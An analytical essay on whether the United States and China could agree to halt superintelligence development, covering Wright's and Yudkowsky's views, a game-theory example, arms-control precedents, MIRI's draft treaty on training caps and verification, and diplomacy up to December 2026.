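Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the democracies must reach superintelligence before China does. Wright told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, that this was a "suicidal ideology", though he thought Amodei was sincere. In a November 2024 conversation with Labenz, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, Wright had objected to the idea of a struggle between democracies and autocracies because it tends to be self-fulfilling.

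His main argument is that the race gets more dangerous towards the end. If both governments believe that the winner will dominate the loser completely, the one slightly behind has a strong reason to attack first, perhaps by bombing data centres. Goldsmith found it hard to believe that the United States would use a superintelligence to bring down the Chinese government, since chaos in China would be a disaster for the world economy. Wright replied that what matters is whether China fears it. He added that many people in Washington have the same fear about China.

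Hendrycks and his co-authors argued in 2025 that the danger of sabotage might keep both sides from trying to dominate, much as the danger of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear war. Wright disagreed in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*. Everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, but governments will differ over what counts as a threatening lead in AI. He thought American officials had already missed one such difference. The most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan. While China could buy them, it had a reason not to start a war that would wreck the factories. Export restrictions have weakened that reason, and if the United States got far enough ahead, China might want to wreck the factories.

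Labenz made the best case he could for racing. He argued that making superintelligence safe may require help from very powerful AI, so a careful company should get as far ahead as possible and then use its lead to work on safety at the critical moment. He thought the lead might be three to six months. Wright answered that if the moment is so delicate, it would be better to slow down to have more time. This is persuasive if the other side slows down too, but it's less clear what Wright would have the United States do if China refused.

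### Where the two men agree and differ

Yudkowsky and Wright agree on more than their different styles suggest. Yudkowsky wrote in his article that anyone who talks about arms races is a fool, and that China must be able to see that the United States isn't seeking an advantage. Wright would call this attention to China's view cognitive empathy. Both think rules in one country won't be enough, and neither expects governments to do what he recommends.

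Wright is nevertheless unhappy with how Yudkowsky delivers his warning. According to Bayesian Investor's review, *The God Test* (2026), Wright's book aimed in part to show Yudkowsky how to warn people properly, and the reviewer thought the book fell somewhat short. Yudkowsky's demands are clearer than Wright's, since he says what should stop and what should happen to a country that carries on. Wright wants slower progress, a serious dialogue and agreed rules, but he says much less about what the rules would forbid.

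Their sharpest difference is over force. Wright told Labenz that the United States should return to the spirit of the UN Charter, under which a country may not attack another that hasn't attacked it. He was talking about foreign policy in general, but the principle would rule out Yudkowsky's airstrike on a non-signatory. In August 2023, though, Wright was willing to consider an arrangement in which the United States and China jointly decided when to use cyberattacks against dangerous AI. He compared it to the Security Council, which can authorise force. But Russia could use its veto there to block a strike on the Russian cluster in Yudkowsky's example.

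Wright's doubts about Hendrycks's theory apply here too. Yudkowsky thinks a clearly worded threat will prevent a war, while Wright thinks governments regularly fail to see how threatening they look. A clear warning would make the coalition's actions harder to misjudge, but it wouldn't persuade Russia's leaders that the coalition was acting in self-defence.

### An illustration with two states

In this example with invented numbers, two states must each choose whether to halt or race. If both halt, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each can expect 50. But if either races, there is a probability p of ruin, which leaves each state with −1,000 instead of any gains. A state that races alone can therefore expect 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p.

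| One state's choice | Other state halts | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, p = 2% | 50 | −20 |
| Race, p = 2% | 78 | 29 |
| Halt, p = 10% | 50 | −100 |
| Race, p = 10% | −10 | −55 |

When p is 2%, each state does better to race whatever the other does, so both race and get 29 each, although they could have had 50 each by halting. When p is 10%, a state does better to halt if the other halts and to race if the other races. Halting becomes the better reply to a halt once p rises above about 4.5%, the point at which racing alone is also worth 50. Racing is still the better reply to a racer at 10%, because the danger exists either way and halting only gives up the possible winnings.

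Each government's choice depends on how large it believes the risk is. If one thinks p is 10% and the other thinks it is 2%, the second will race, and the first will race too once it realises this. Cooperation requires both to be worried and each to know that the other is.

Even then, the states need some trust in each other. If the chance of ruin is 10%, halting is the better bet only for a state that thinks the other is at least 43% likely to halt. In general, this minimum is (1 − p) / 21p, where p is the chance of ruin, so it is about 90% when p is 5% and only about 5% when p is 50%. A state as sure of ruin as Yudkowsky is would therefore need hardly any trust, so it makes sense for him to concentrate on convincing governments of the danger. Wright is much less sure of ruin, so he has good reason to care about how well governments get along.

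Force changes the payoffs instead. At 2%, a punishment that lowered a lone racer's payoff by more than 28 would make halting the better choice when the other side halts. Yudkowsky's airstrike is a punishment of this kind, but the example leaves out the risk that an airstrike would lead to war.

The example also assumes that losing the race is no worse than missing out on the winnings. A government that expects a victorious rival to dominate it might value losing at −500 instead of 0. At a p of 10%, it would then need to be 89% sure that its rival will halt, instead of 43%. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether China wants to impose its system on other countries. Wright thinks Washington assumes that it does and has barely examined the assumption.

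The example also makes cooperation less attractive by assuming that one racer is as likely to cause ruin as two, although competitors may cut corners. Wright told Goldsmith that OpenAI had brought forward a release after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success, and that Hendrycks had shown him that OpenAI skipped some of its usual checks. If the risk were 5% with one racer and 10% with two, halting would be slightly better than racing even if the other side raced, at −50 rather than −55.

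Finally, each state here chooses once, without seeing what the other does. A real halt would last for years, and a government that caught the other side cheating could start training again. The sooner it could expect to detect cheating, the less trust it would need at the start.

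## Evidence on whether states could agree to a halt and enforce it

Two treaties that members have broken give a fair idea of how well inspection can detect cheating. They are the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193.

### Nuclear and chemical weapons

Under the NPT, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they accepted monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check stocks of uranium and plutonium against each country's declared figures, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,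 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 700 monitored facilities. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

Nuclear inspection works best on material that a country has declared. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited, and they learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Inspectors did detect a problem in North Korea, where their samples in 1992 suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. But North Korea refused them further access, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions haven't persuaded it to disarm. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built their own nuclear weapons.

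The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members. Countries had to declare their stockpiles and factories and destroy them in front of international inspectors. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of nerve gas have peaceful uses. A member that suspects another of a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's Executive Council vote to stop it.

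No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demanded a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, although members had plenty of reason to suspect violations. Syria joined in 2013, gave up its declared stockpile, and went on using chemical weapons. The other members eventually suspended its voting rights.

Arms control has a decent record. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the declared chemical stockpiles are gone. But that record would be terrible for a halt, which on Yudkowsky's view must not fail even once. Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, accept this, and say the precedents show that such arrangements are possible, not that they would succeed with AI.

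AI is also harder to define and measure than nuclear weapons. The computing needed to train a given AI shrinks considerably from year to year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous. A halt would also have to start with the two countries that are furthest ahead, whereas the NPT lets the established nuclear powers keep their weapons.

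The agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer match in that respect. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for thirteen years of inspections, and the START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of visits in its first few years, so distrust between two great powers doesn't rule out inspection. But those inspectors counted missiles that belonged to governments, while most AI chips belong to companies that earn money from them.

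### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed numbers for a cap on training, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through all fifteen articles of the proposed agreement. The United States and China would start the agreement and bring in other countries. The two would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work.

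The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. It measures clusters of chips against the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
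| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so the ban starts at less than a tenth of the computation used to train a model from 2023. Companies could keep running their existing chatbots but couldn't train new ones on anything like the present scale.

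Each country would have 120 days to gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and register them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The largest data centres could stay where they are, in private hands.

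Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables.

New chips should be easier to track than old ones, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Taiwan isn't a member of the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

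The draft also restricts research into making training more efficient, spreading it across many sites, and designing better AI chips. Any training run above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list.

A government accused of cheating would have five days to reply. Other members could respond with sanctions. In an emergency, or if everything else had failed, they could use a targeted cyberattack or military strike. This last option keeps Yudkowsky's airstrike but adds a duty to limit the damage and a review by the Executive Council. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and the others would use that year to make sure it couldn't build a superintelligence after leaving.

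The draft's challenge inspections look weaker than those in the chemical weapons treaty it imitates. The Executive Council must approve them and acts only by consensus, so China or the United States could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries keep using their own intelligence services. A refusal would also suggest a violation, but a government would then have to decide whether to abandon the agreement based on a suspicion.

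### Hidden chips, better algorithms and open models

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The agencies would rely on satellites, sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians.

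There is good evidence for the claim about large sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a campus in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They bought commercial satellite images, counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much power the buildings could use. Combining this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. A government with spy satellites should do better. But Huawei wasn't hiding the campus, and the images don't show what the chips are computing.

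The smaller sites are the main difficulty. Under the draft's efficiency assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about twelve days and reach 10²⁵ in about four months. Roughly 1,300 of Huawei's 910C chips would match that cluster, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026. China could therefore hide a cluster of this size by leaving about one in 700 of those chips off the register.

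The plan can still work despite this because the cap is so low. By 2025, companies had already trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a cheater who reached that level would only match AI that already existed. This gives inspectors time to find a secret project before it surpasses that AI.

Better algorithms would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep unmonitored, would now need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. If the trend continued for a little over four years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a week. Single discoveries can also bring sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

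This is why the authors want to restrict research, though they dislike the idea. They argue that governments could enforce it because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. It employed tens of thousands of people in breach of a 1972 treaty, and Western governments learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors, so the case isn't a fair test of MIRI's proposal, but it shows that a closed state can keep a great many researchers quiet.

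AI may soon do much of this research itself. In November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI development might be approaching a point where it involved little or no human work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Inspectors would then have fewer people to interview. They would instead have to work out whether a model was answering customers or inventing a better training method, which is harder than spotting a large training run. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI reached this stage.

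Open-weight models raise a different problem, because anyone can download them and the copies can't be recalled. The authors concede that governments can't stop people from using such models. Governments would instead try to stop anyone from greatly improving them, which is the purpose of the 10²³ limit on further training. But sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks without appearing on the register. The plan is tolerable as long as the models already in circulation aren't dangerous and a few weeks' extra training can't make them so, but that becomes less safe to assume with each more capable release.

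### Sabotage instead of inspection

States might also hold one another back without a treaty by threatening sabotage, though Wright doubted this would work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction. It argues that a government has reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project because the government's survival is at risk if the rival loses control of the system, and the rival becomes too powerful to resist if it keeps control.

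Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model and escalate to destroying data centres. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on the threat of sabotage may be the default, but it is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. The paper lists earlier attacks on nuclear programmes, including Allied sabotage in Nazi Germany and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran.

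Those cases suggest that sabotage delays a weapons programme but is a poor deterrent. Iran kept enriching uranium after the cyberattacks, and North Korea built a bomb despite American efforts to interfere. No nuclear power has tried to bomb another's most valuable industry, as China or the United States would be doing at the top of the ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impractical. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, and a small misjudgement could start a war.

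The main advantage of sabotage over MIRI's plan is that it doesn't require states to sign an agreement. But it requires much of the same information, which inspectors can gather more safely than spies. The two approaches could also support each other. Chips kept in a few declared places are easier to disable, so a country that broke the agreement would have less hope of finishing before others stopped it.

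### What governments were doing by December 2026

The United States and China had started talking about AI, but not about a halt. When US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*), but Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, described only an agreement to discuss one.

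The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

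MIRI imagines governments adopting its draft in stages, starting with simple promises about how they will use AI, then setting up secure channels between officials, and only later negotiating limits on training. The Shenzhen understanding and the incident channel would fit early in that sequence. But the two governments did not announce two other early steps on MIRI's list, tracking chips domestically and warning each other before major training runs, which would make it possible to verify a later halt.

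According to Mills, Xi's public position is that AI should remain "under human control". That's compatible with a halt, but also with training the largest models China can build. Trump has opposed new rules more openly. In September he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", and Bloomberg reported that in November he told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". A bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but it hasn't become law.

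Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, something between talks and a treaty. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree it. The compact would require that people be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts check the developers' work. It would also aim to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

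Burnham's announcement contains no cap on training and no penalty for a country that ignores the compact. Independent checks would still be useful practice for verifying a halt. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block anything he considered robust regulation.

### Unequal compute

China and the United States would give up different things in a halt because their computing resources are unequal. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger campus, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. The gap in chip production is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

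China has far fewer chips than the United States, which gives it a good reason to want a halt to the race but also a reason to distrust one. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could start training again with much more hardware. Even while it held, American companies could run many more copies of existing models. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit chip production, and China would probably refuse any limit that made its disadvantage permanent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI cites as a precedent for numerical caps, allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

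The gap tempts American officials to keep going. Bessent said that US laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But having far more chips doesn't guarantee a long lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, the United States would be giving up a much shorter lead than the size of its data centres suggests.

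Washington could also offer China chips in return for inspections, since MIRI's draft would normally let members buy them from one another. Instead, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can still buy, while building up its own chip industry. If that continues, American chips will become a weaker incentive to accept inspections.
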